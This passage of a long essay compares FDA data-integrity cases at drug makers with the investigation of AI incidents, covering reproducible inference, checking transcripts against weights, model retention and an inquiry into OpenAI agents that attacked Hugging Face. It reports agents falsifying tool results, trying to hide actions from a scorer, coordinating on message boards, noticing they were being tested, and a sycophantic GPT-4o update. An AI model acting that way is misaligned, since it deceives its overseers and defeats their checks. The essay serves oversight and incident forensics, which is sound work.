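On November 22, 2022, FDA inspectors arrived at an Intas plant in Gujarat, India. On the first day, they saw employees tearing up original records, according to the Form 483 quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Burn after reading*. They also found a truck full of bags of shredded and torn documents. According to the warning letter, an analyst had poured acetic acid into a bin of weighing slips. Another employee reported the analyst to laboratory managers that day, but Intas did not start an investigation until November 28.

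Some of the torn paper was the only copy of a result. The instrument that produced it could have saved the data electronically, but the laboratory did not use that function. One analyst told inspectors that staff had weighed the same samples of amitriptyline, an antidepressant, several times without reporting every result. The times on the printouts also did not match those in the laboratory's main database.

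Other problems at the plant involved omissions. Intas made a fourth batch of an injectable drug to check that its process worked, and the batch failed because of an impurity. Its report on the process omitted this batch but included a fifth. In the microbiology laboratory, an analyst counted two touching colonies as one, against the written procedure, and an instrument later showed that they were different species. The plant had recorded no results above its action limits in its cleanest areas for nearly three years.

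Intas also aborted hundreds of chromatography runs between January 2020 and November 2022. Analysts may abort a run because an instrument has failed, but they also sometimes start a run to preview the result and stop it if they don't like what they see. The FDA acknowledged that the laboratory had investigated each aborted run, but faulted Intas for not adequately looking for patterns across them.

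In May 2023, the FDA inspected a second Intas plant, where workers checked vials of injectable drugs for particles and other defects. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-24-12* (2023), they had manipulated the defect counts since 2021 to keep batches within the limits. At least nine of them had entered identical numbers for every type of defect. Comparing a few of the sheets would have easily revealed this, but the quality department was not properly reviewing them.

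In November 2023, the FDA put this plant on import alert as well. Inspectors had cited similar problems at both plants in 2019, and Intas had proposed specific remedies each time.

### Letters from 2025 and 2026

Recent letters show much the same failures. McDowall cites two letters from March and April 2025, sent to International Laboratories Corporation and Mentha & Allied Products. Together, they describe managers' responsibility for falsified data and analysts who could delete records and change the times on them.

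Shared logins still appear in several letters. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *FDA cites firms for CGMP violations, failure to submit PMA application* that Ava Inc. used one username and password for its impurity-testing equipment. In its April 2026 letter to Ava, the FDA (2026) demanded a "comprehensive, independent assessment of computer system security and integrity", including passwords, audit trails and backups. RAPS's *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records* describes a letter to Genzyme, where the agency could not always trace record changes to a particular person.

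FDA warning letters also cite weak controls over deletion. *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion* covers an April 2026 letter to the French firm Fareva Amboise. *Data Integrity Problems as Main Topic of an FDA Warning Letter* describes another company, where all the laboratory staff shared an account that could delete files and inspectors found relevant files in the computer's recycle bin. Managers there had not reviewed the audit trail before releasing a batch, though the FDA had cited the company for the same failure in 2017.

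Some records describe work that nobody did. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* quotes a letter to a company whose microbiologist recorded collecting routine samples, then admitted they "were never actually taken". The FDA put all drugs from that plant on import alert in April 2026. The microbiologist's entry was false when it was written, as were the tool results that agents falsified in July.

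### What these failures would look like in AI

Investigators of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic documented AI counterparts to some of these failures. The table marks a counterpart as "possible" if those incidents include no example of it.

| Failure at a drug company | AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Staff share one login (Ava) | Many agents use one credential | Documented: OpenAI's research workloads shared an Artifactory credential |
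| Staff invent a result (the microbiologist) | An agent falsifies a tool call | Documented: at least 96 transcripts from July |
| Nobody reads the audit trail (Able) | Nobody reads the transcripts closely enough to notice an incident | Documented: Anthropic found an intrusion from January in August |
| Records disappear (Intas) | Parts of a transcript disappear | Documented as accidental loss: container resets erased some of OpenAI's |
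| Staff destroy records when inspectors arrive (Intas) | Staff delete transcripts after an alert | Possible |
| Analysts try a test before the official one | A developer tries an evaluation informally and logs only the official run | Possible |
| Analysts retest until a sample passes (Able) | A developer repeats a safety evaluation until the model passes | Possible |
| A report omits a failed batch (Intas) | A safety report omits a failed run | Possible |
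| Staff give a false test date (Ranbaxy) | A developer gives a false date for a test or for discovering an incident | Possible |
| A record carries the signature of someone who was absent (Ranbaxy) | A log shows a human approval that no human gave | Possible |

Most of the documented counterparts involve agents, accidents or poor design. Those that would require dishonest staff are possible but undocumented. This is only weak evidence that AI developers are more honest than drug companies, because the developers chose which records to share, and Able also looked honest to inspectors who read only its printouts.

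Repeating an evaluation until the model passes may be the most worrying failure. The developer does not have to forge anything, and will often have a legitimate reason to rerun a test, such as a bug in the harness. If a model has a 20% chance of passing a safety evaluation on any one run, the chance of at least one pass in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A regulator who saw only the transcript of a passing run would be badly misled, even if that transcript were complete, accurate and properly hashed.

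Numbering every run before it starts would reveal the failed attempts, but the developer might still have an excuse for rejecting them. Intas blamed several failed results on contamination during sample preparation, and the FDA objected that the company never explained why other samples, prepared by the same analyst in the same conditions, were unaffected. Likewise, if an AI developer blames a failed run on a harness bug, a reviewer should ask whether the runs that passed had the same bug.

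### How many letters cite data integrity

Published counts give very different answers. The table shows figures that IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, collected from other people's analyses.

| Letters counted | Share that cite data integrity |
|---|---|
| Drug manufacturing letters, fiscal year 2016 | About 80% |
| The same, fiscal year 2018, without compounding pharmacies | 57% |
| All warning letters, fiscal year 2025 | About 15% |
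| 85 letters reviewed in 2025, by location of the site | India 60%, China 21%, United States 10% |

The 80% and 15% figures cover different kinds of letters, so the fall does not show that records became more honest. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) counts 303 letters about drugs and biological products in fiscal year 2025, of which only 135 followed an inspection. Most of the others concerned websites, labels or advertising, so the FDA had no reason to look at laboratory records. If the 15% refers to those 303 letters, it comes to about 45, or a third of the letters that followed an inspection.

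The differences between countries are also hard to interpret, because the percentages describe firms that had already received a letter. They don't show that 60% of Indian factories have unreliable records. The review of 85 letters (BioProcess Online, 2025) also found that 87% of them recommended hiring a manufacturing consultant, and saw this as a sign of deeper weaknesses in how the firms managed quality.

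Most inspections don't lead to a letter. Reed Smith's *FDA Inspections in 2025* gives about 1,930 drug inspections and 167 drug letters for fiscal year 2024. Even if every letter had followed an inspection, that would be about one letter for every twelve inspections. RAPS reports that the share of inspected sites needing no action or only voluntary improvements that year ranged from 87% in India to 98% in Europe.

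These figures probably leave out some fraud, because inspectors can miss it, as they did for years at Able. They probably also overstate how common the problem is, because inspectors go where they have reason to expect trouble, as they did when they returned to Able in 2005. The average factory may therefore be better than the average inspected one. Nobody can calculate from the letters how many drug records are false, but the problem seems to have persisted. In 2024, an FDA official called data integrity the "biggest issue" that investigators identify in the field (Craven, 2024, *Data integrity is ‘biggest issue’ for drug, API firms during inspections*).

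### Did the rules fail, or did they make fraud provable?

There is a good case that the rules failed. Able falsified results for about six years while subject to them. Ranbaxy sent the FDA dates it had already admitted were false, and Intas had similar problems at both plants three or four years after promising to fix them. McDowall writes that laboratories have learned "very little" in the 20 years since Able. He argues that falsification has just become subtler in companies willing to cheat. For example, an analyst can alter the data from an instrument check so that the check appears to have failed, then use this as an excuse to discard an unwelcome run.

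McDowall also thinks that many companies, particularly larger ones, have closed the gaps in their controls. Warning letters are bad evidence on this point, because the FDA does not send them to firms for honestly recording a failed test. To measure how much honesty the rules produce, researchers would need to compare similar factories with and without the rules, which the letters do not allow.

The case that the rules made fraud provable is strongest where a system automatically recorded what people did. At the Czech company Interpharm Praha, laboratory staff had full access to the chromatography data and used that access to delete results and redraw peaks by hand. The audit trail recorded every change, and *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* reports that more than 5,000 of its about 9,000 entries were for actions of this kind.

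The rules also made these cases easier to prosecute, because the government did not have to prove that a patient had been injured. CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* notes that the government did not allege that Ranbaxy's drugs had harmed anyone. AI laws that apply only after deaths or a billion dollars in damage give regulators no comparable way to act on false records alone.

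The cases in FDA warning letters make the rules look better at exposing fraud than they are, because people who leave no traces don't appear in the letters. One of the instruments at Intas had no audit trail, and the FDA wrote that "unreported raw data could not be detected" when quality staff reviewed its results. *Equipment Qualification, Computer System Validation and Audit Trail* describes another firm with lost data, wrong timestamps and no audit trail. The FDA asked that firm to assess the effect of the missing data, which is hard to do once the data is gone.

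The rules seem to have helped prove fraud much more than they prevented it, and they helped prove it only when the system kept a record that its users couldn't erase and someone had a reason to look at it. Able's system kept such a record well before 2005, but this made no difference until the inspectors came back.

### Why people falsify, and why others report them

According to McDowall, Able's policy was that every batch would pass or someone would lose their job. This made it riskier for a chemist to record a failure honestly than to change a sample weight, at least until somebody checked. An AI company could create similar pressure by setting a model's release date before running the safety tests and treating any failure as a delay caused by the testing team.

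The rules can add to the pressure. Drug companies must investigate every unexplained failure, which takes time and may hold up a batch. The workers at the second Intas plant changed their counts "to avoid a deviation and investigation". A duty to investigate every alert about an AI agent would carry the same risk. Engineers might raise the threshold for alerts or classify a strange action as a harness fault. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the first stage of an investigation short and by checking a sample of the dismissed alerts as well as those the company took seriously.

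Personal penalties give people a reason to resist pressure to falsify results. Shah went to prison, and the FDA later barred five former Able employees, for five years each, from working for companies that sell or seek to sell approved drugs. But the last of those bans came in 2018, 13 years after the company collapsed. Punishment that slow probably does little to deter a chemist whose manager wants a passing result within days.

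Insiders helped expose both Able and Ranbaxy. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a case on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. Thakur received about $48.6 million, roughly a fifth of the federal government's share of the civil settlement. CBS News reports that his 2007 lawsuit largely revealed the company's problems, although inspectors had found the refrigerated samples a year earlier.

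That law would not reward most whistleblowers at AI companies. It applies to false claims for public money, and it covered Ranbaxy's case because government health programmes paid for the company's drugs. An employee who knew that a developer had run a safety test ten times and reported only the last result might have no case unless the government had relied on that result when buying the model. Lawmakers would have to create a separate reward to provide the same incentive.

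Reporting a problem inside the company is less reliable. The Intas employee who saw a colleague destroying records told laboratory managers on the day the inspectors arrived, but the company took six days to open an investigation. An insider's senior position does not guarantee honest reporting either. Shah ran the department that was supposed to catch false results, and admitted to taking part in the conspiracy.

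Unannounced inspections can also help, because they give dishonest staff less time to remove evidence. If the truck at Intas had left a day earlier, the inspectors would have found far less. One laboratory manager resorted to telling employees to stand shoulder to shoulder to keep an investigator away from the equipment, according to a letter that McDowall cites. But an employee at an AI company can delete a folder of transcripts in seconds, before an inspector who has just arrived could stop them. Unannounced inspections of AI developers would therefore work best if an outsider already held hashes of the transcripts and a count of the runs.

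## Whether an incident can be reproduced from saved weights and prompts

US drug rules also require manufacturers to keep reserve samples of every batch, so a laboratory can test the drug again if someone doubts the first result. An investigator of an AI incident could try something similar by running the agent again. In the database case, this would mean loading the same checkpoint, giving it the same prompts and seeing whether it sends the delete command, but other conditions of the original run would have to match too.

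| What must match | In the database case | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The weights running at 14:03:07 | The investigator tests another model |
| System prompt | Version 31 | The agent may lack an instruction it had at the time, or have a new one |
| Harness | Build 5.2.1, including how it shortens long text | The model receives different text |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Temperature 0.7, and the number from which the software generates its random choices | The model picks different words |
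| Serving software and hardware | The program that runs the model, and the type and number of chips | Rounding changes, or a fault disappears |
| Tool versions | The file search the agent used to find the password | The search returns other files |
| The outside world | The company's files and the customer database as they stood that afternoon | The agent faces a different situation |

The outside world is the hardest to restore, because the agent has changed it. The company could load a backup of the database onto an isolated machine. Or the harness could play back the recorded result of each tool call, which works until the agent makes a call that is not in the transcript. If the agent opens a different file at entry 12, the harness has no recorded result to return. The July breach would be even harder to re-run, because hundreds of agents were reading each other's messages and a delay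 of a few minutes could change what each one read.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the token with the highest score, so its answers to the same prompt should be identical. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

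The differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A model's chips keep more digits than this, but they do billions of such sums for every token.

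A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition changes with the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch is small, the chip splits the sum between two spare cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch is large, one core adds all four numbers in turn. The score of a token in one customer's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

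Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores can finish is not the main cause of varying outputs, although many engineers had thought it was. A server would also produce the same outputs again if it received exactly the same requests from everyone. To replay the database deletion on an ordinary server, an investigator might therefore need to recreate the batches that the agent's requests shared with other customers' requests that afternoon.

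Rounding rarely changes a token, because two tokens have to be almost tied, but one changed token can affect all the later ones. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server and compared the answers, each 512 tokens long. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, most pairs of answers matched at almost no positions, because the model chooses each new token based on the ones it has already written.

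*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also significantly change a model's responses. The problem is worst for reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. An agent's transcript may run to millions of tokens, so an investigator who starts from the first prompt is very unlikely to reach the same delete command by the same steps.

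### What repeatable serving costs

Thinking Machines fixed this by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. The fix makes the chip slower, because the work can no longer always be divided in the fastest way. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 55 seconds on the repeatable one. The company cut the 55 seconds to 42 by improving one component.

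vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now offer similar modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's took about 24% to 55% longer in its tests, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The cost can also fall on other customers. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together at 931 tokens a second. When just one of them needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to 415.

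Later designs avoid much of this slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text normally, then recheck it a short stretch at a time with a calculation whose shape never changes. If a token differs, the server resumes from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no such correction, and requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check. Zhao and colleagues instead fill each batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, so that the chip always divides the work the same way. Their method handled 15% to 324% more work than fixing the order of addition, on models including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.

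A company could accept this overhead for an agent that has the password to its customer database, even if it would not for a chatbot on its website. It would have to turn on repeatable serving in advance, because turning it on after an incident cannot make the original run repeatable.

The repeatable modes also don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the server split up the prompt, and how it stored and reused earlier work. Three of the four configurations passed every test on one small Llama model, but all four failed some tests in every category on a small Gemma model. Qin and colleagues then built their own server, with a machine-checked proof that these variations cannot change its output. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. On a simulated agent workload, it was faster than vLLM's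 repeatable modes but slower than SGLang's.

That proof covers only one GPU, and the largest models need many. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues promise the same output on different hardware or with a different number format. A developer that wants an exact replay of a run three years from now would have to keep the chips and the serving software as well as the weights.

### Checking a transcript against the weights

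An investigator can test whether a transcript came from a particular model without regenerating it. They feed the recorded text to the model and compare each recorded token with the one the model would have produced at that position. Because each prediction is based on the recorded text, a mismatch at one token doesn't affect the later comparisons.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how to check a transcript against saved weights and prompts when the tokens were sampled randomly. The model gives each possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an investigator who has the seed can reproduce them. Suppose the transcript contains "customer", but the investigator calculates a total of 9.30 for "customer" and 9.31 for "test". Rounding could easily explain that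 gap. A gap of 4 would suggest different weights or settings, especially if similar gaps kept appearing.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, their method could distinguish almost perfectly between the proper model and a copy compressed to four bits per weight. A provider that named one checkpoint and ran another would probably fail this test, even if its servers had no hardware attestation. Cryptographic proofs would give more certainty, but one method that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a small model.

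The same check might reveal that someone had rewritten the agent's reasoning after the deletion, because the model would be unlikely to have generated the new words. It would not detect false tool results, such as those that agents falsified in July, because the model receives tool results as input rather than generating them.

The investigator also needs to know exactly how the serving software used the seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, which may not draw a random number if its settings leave only one possible token. vLLM draws one anyway, so the same seed can give the two programs different random numbers for later tokens. The log entry for the database case therefore also needs the seed and the version of the serving software. Differences in hardware make the test less sensitive. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues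 had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs.

### Three failures from 2025

In the spring and summer of 2025, three AI products misbehaved, one because of new weights, one because of a new system prompt, and one because of faulty serving software. An investigator could not have told from the product's name which of these had changed.

On April 25, OpenAI rolled out new weights for GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and gave users an earlier version, which it could do only because it had kept one. Willison's (2025) commentary of the same title notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had already had five major updates. If someone came to harm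 after a conversation on April 28, the name "GPT-4o" and the date might not show which version the person had used, because some users could still have had the update while others had the earlier version.

In May, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's statement that the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". This required no change to the weights. An investigator who loaded the right checkpoint with the approved prompt would probably have seen nothing unusual. They would need the altered prompt to reproduce the behaviour, and an audit trail like those in drug factories to show who changed the prompt and when.

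The serving faults were at Anthropic, whose users began to complain in August about the quality of Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another produced broken code or odd characters, such as Thai or Chinese in some replies to English prompts, and the third made the system choose worse responses too often. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

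Saved weights and prompts would not have reproduced these faults, since a server working correctly would have given a normal answer. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and at least one fault occurred only on Google's chips. Whether that fault appeared could depend on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. An investigator would have needed to know which server handled each request and what software it was running.

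Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. The company explains, in a passage that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, that its controls limit engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine the conversations they "needed to identify or reproduce bugs". *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of the incident, shows that the company had found the root causes by September 12, more than a month after the quality began to fall. A button that lets users attach a conversation to a complaint would reduce such delays without giving engineers access to everyone else's conversations.

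Running a model on another company's servers can add more variation. Karvonen and colleagues report that when Moonshot compared providers of its open-weight model Kimi K2, some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in how the model made tool calls. To reproduce an incident involving an agent, knowing the provider may matter almost as much as knowing the model.

### Repeated trials

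Even a perfect replay of the database deletion would show only that the recorded inputs were enough to produce it, not whether the agent does this often or which input mattered. To learn that, an investigator has to run the agent many times, with a new seed each time, and count the deletions.

Suppose the investigator starts the agent just before it opens the file that describes the customer database as test data. The agent deletes the database in 30 of 200 runs, or 15%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 11% and 21%. The investigator then corrects the file, and the agent deletes the database in 2 of another 200 runs, which is strong evidence that the file was a main cause. If the rate had stayed near 15%, the investigator would look instead at the harness or the model.

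Small rounding differences matter much less in repeated trials than in exact replay, because they add only slightly to the randomness already present. The investigator still needs the checkpoint, the prompts, the harness and a realistic copy of the company's files, but not the same chips or batches. Repeated trials should therefore remain possible long after exact replay becomes impractical.

Reproducing an incident takes many runs if the behaviour is rare. If an agent deletes a database once in 5,000 runs, an investigator would need about 15,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Starting partway through the transcript makes the behaviour more common, since the agent is already in the situation that led to it. But the 15% in the example is the rate from that point onwards, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent deletes databases in ordinary work.

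Anthropic's re-runs of the Claude intrusions worked this way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used the approach on a much larger scale to study why models take unauthorised actions. It built 11 test environments and identified 12 factors that might matter, such as whether a human was overseeing the AI. It then ran more than 600,000 evaluations on 23 models, switching the factors on and off at random to estimate how much each one changed the rate of unauthorised actions.

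Trials can also help distinguish a confused model from a scheming one. *Why did my model do that* calls this work "model forensics" and argues that investigators need ways to exonerate a model as well as incriminate it, because confusion and scheming need very different fixes. Its experiments include models that cheated by taking shortcuts and models that deceived people about sabotaged tests. But trials may not settle disputes about motive. One commenter discussing *Why did my model do that* describes running many variations of an experiment because people kept objecting that the model was merely confused, even though it had consistently recognised the strategy it was using to get away with misbehaviour.

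A re-run may also fail to reproduce the original behaviour if the model detects that it is being tested. Trajectory Labs' agents twice detected that its local copy of Epoch AI's website was a copy. An investigator should check the chains of thought for signs of this and, if there are any, treat a low rate of misbehaviour with caution.

### What METR asked for

METR proposed a fuller investigation in a July 2026 blog post, just before its staff went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, and interview staff. They should also have complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents acted. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones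 could establish basic facts sooner.

METR also wants investigators to find out how the behaviour arose in training. They would begin by having a language model search the training data for similar incidents and count them. If some of the data looked suspicious, they could try an ablation, in which the developer retrains the model without that data and checks whether the behaviour changes.

OpenAI reports that training sometimes reinforced its research model's use of improvised message boards. To test whether that reinforcement led to the board in July, OpenAI could retrain the model without those training episodes and put both versions in the same environment. If the retrained model set up message boards just as often, the episodes were probably not the main cause. OpenAI might need to repeat the retraining, because two training runs can produce somewhat different models even on the same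 data.

Retraining a large model from scratch would be very expensive, but a developer with a checkpoint from just before the suspicious data entered training can repeat only the training that followed. An ablation therefore requires the developer to keep the training data, the rewards it gave and a series of checkpoints, none of which would appear in an incident transcript.

The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, an online copy of the report, complained that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow.

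Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. OpenAI's own researchers could not query it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents and might behave differently from the internal model in the same situation.

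Repeated trials might have answered some questions that the transcripts left open. For example, many agents wanted to disguise their actions from the scorer but did not worry that it might read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this in training or from the published paper on ExploitGym. An investigator could rerun the agents without access to the paper and see whether they still ignored the risk.

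It is also unclear why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. An investigator could give the model the same request several hundred times, sometimes from another agent and sometimes from an anonymous web page, and compare how often it agreed to each source.

### Keeping a withdrawn model

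Storage is a minor obstacle. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a 20-terabyte hard drive could hold ten checkpoints. A developer that saved one every week for a year would need 104 terabytes, or six drives. To resume training from a checkpoint, it would also need the training software's running totals, which with a common method take another 12 bytes per parameter. That brings each checkpoint to 14 terabytes and the year's total to 728 terabytes.

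Saving the weights after every training update would be harder to justify, since 10,000 updates would take up 20,000 terabytes even without the running totals. But OpenAI's research model was still in training when agents were using the earlier message boards, so the agents that posted there in May were probably running on different weights from those that attacked Hugging Face. If each transcript recorded the training step, an investigator could run trials on the nearest saved checkpoint, but would also have to check that the behaviour didn't change much between that checkpoint and the next.

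The stronger objection to keeping the weights is that someone might steal them. A thief could run the model without any monitoring, and the developer could never get it back. OpenAI's research model would be especially dangerous if stolen, because its agents had already broken into a real company. The thief might be another agent, so a withdrawn model should not be stored on any system that agents can reach.

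Deleting the weights would remove the risk of theft, but it would also destroy evidence that a transcript cannot replace. Nobody could run new trials, check a disputed transcript against the model, or test whether a new safeguard would have stopped the behaviour. Deletion might not get rid of the behaviour either. Wijk and colleagues point out that a research model can influence later products, for example by generating their training data, though they did not investigate whether this model had. If a later model started to build message boards, its developer would want the old model for comparison.

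After a serious incident, a developer should probably keep the weights, encrypted and offline, for at least as long as it keeps the transcripts. It could split the decryption key among several parties, as it might for customers' transcripts, so that no single employee could start the model. Running the model would be riskier than storing it, but many trials don't require the model to attack anything. The harness can give the model the transcript up to a certain point, record the next command it writes, and stop without running the command.

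OpenAI's decision to encrypt its research model leaves it possible to reproduce the incident, if the company also keeps the decryption key and the software needed to run the model. In its statement, OpenAI set no date for deleting the weights and no conditions under which outsiders could use them.

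## Who should hold the records and who should examine them

OpenAI also decided which outsiders could read the July transcripts, how long they had, and how much of what they learned they could publish. It could have investigated alone. A developer would have less control if it had to deposit its records with an independent custodian or hand them to a public investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

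| Arrangement | Who could withhold evidence | Who could alter it | Who might misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | Its staff, or agents that have broken into its systems | Staff with a stake in the answer, and their AI tools |
| Outside evaluators inside the developer | The developer, through the scope, the data it supplies and its redactions | The same people and agents | Evaluators short of time or background, and their AI tools |
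| Independent custodian | The developer before the deposit, the custodian afterwards | The developer before the deposit, the custodian afterwards unless someone else has the hashes | Whoever examines the records, since the custodian need not read them |
| Public investigator | The developer, at the risk of a legal penalty, or the government itself | The developer, until the investigator takes custody | Officials who depend on the developer's engineers to explain its systems |

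### The developer alone

A developer that investigates itself exposes the fewest secrets and has the best access to the evidence, because its staff know the systems and can search every log. In July, OpenAI promised a thorough review with external advisers and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

The public then has to accept the company's omissions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. It also contains no code, while Hugging Face's slightly shorter account includes code and evidence from the company's systems. The outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, filled part of the gap by reporting that each agent was told to use only one specified flaw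 and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

A company can also give a misleading impression without writing anything false. In August, Anthropic published a report saying that using AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

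*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger form of self-investigation, in which internal auditors would have unrestricted access to the company's information and report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Such an auditor could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27. But the auditors would still work for the company, and the board may prefer to keep their findings quiet. At Able Laboratories, the head of the quality department, which was supposed to catch false results, joined the fraud.

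### The terms of the July inquiry

OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood Research two days on its premises, and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. On July 29, they agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed publicly, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, whether its safeguards worked, and how well it handled the incident. It also excluded whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

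The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to supply. They started with about 80 transcripts and a reconstruction of 150,000 message board entries. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which reached them late on the last day of the first visit.

On August 3, they asked for broader data to check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long. After the second visit, they warned that they probably had only a minority of the activity. OpenAI checked, agreed, and invited them back to study the larger set, where they found the falsified tool calls. OpenAI deserves credit for widening the data, but it was free to refuse, and a report published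 in early August would have missed one of the inquiry's main findings.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the visit. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the internal model was trained and used, which are relevant to the cause. At the start of the published report, the researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because readers can't see the redacted material to judge for themselves.

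The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They write that they were conscious that they might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Still, even an honest investigator has a reason to soften a report if they need the company's goodwill for the next inquiry.

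METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR probably depended less on the credits than on OpenAI's other help, which would have been harder to replace. METR could have paid for the credits, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But OpenAI also let the team use Sol without the filters that block work on hacking, and raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

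Jackson and Ford (2026) give the critics' case in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, published in the newsletter Transformer. They praise the researchers but object that three people had six days to study more than a thousand long transcripts, and that the fuller data arrived late. They write that the company that built the model "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw".

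METR replies that the access was valuable and set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and nine of its researchers answered questions at length while the company's own investigation was still under way. The inquiry also found evidence of falsified transcripts, which OpenAI did not acknowledge in its own report, so the public learned more than OpenAI would have disclosed alone. But this does not refute the critics' main complaint. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, wrote after publication that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

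### Transcripts that only an AI can read

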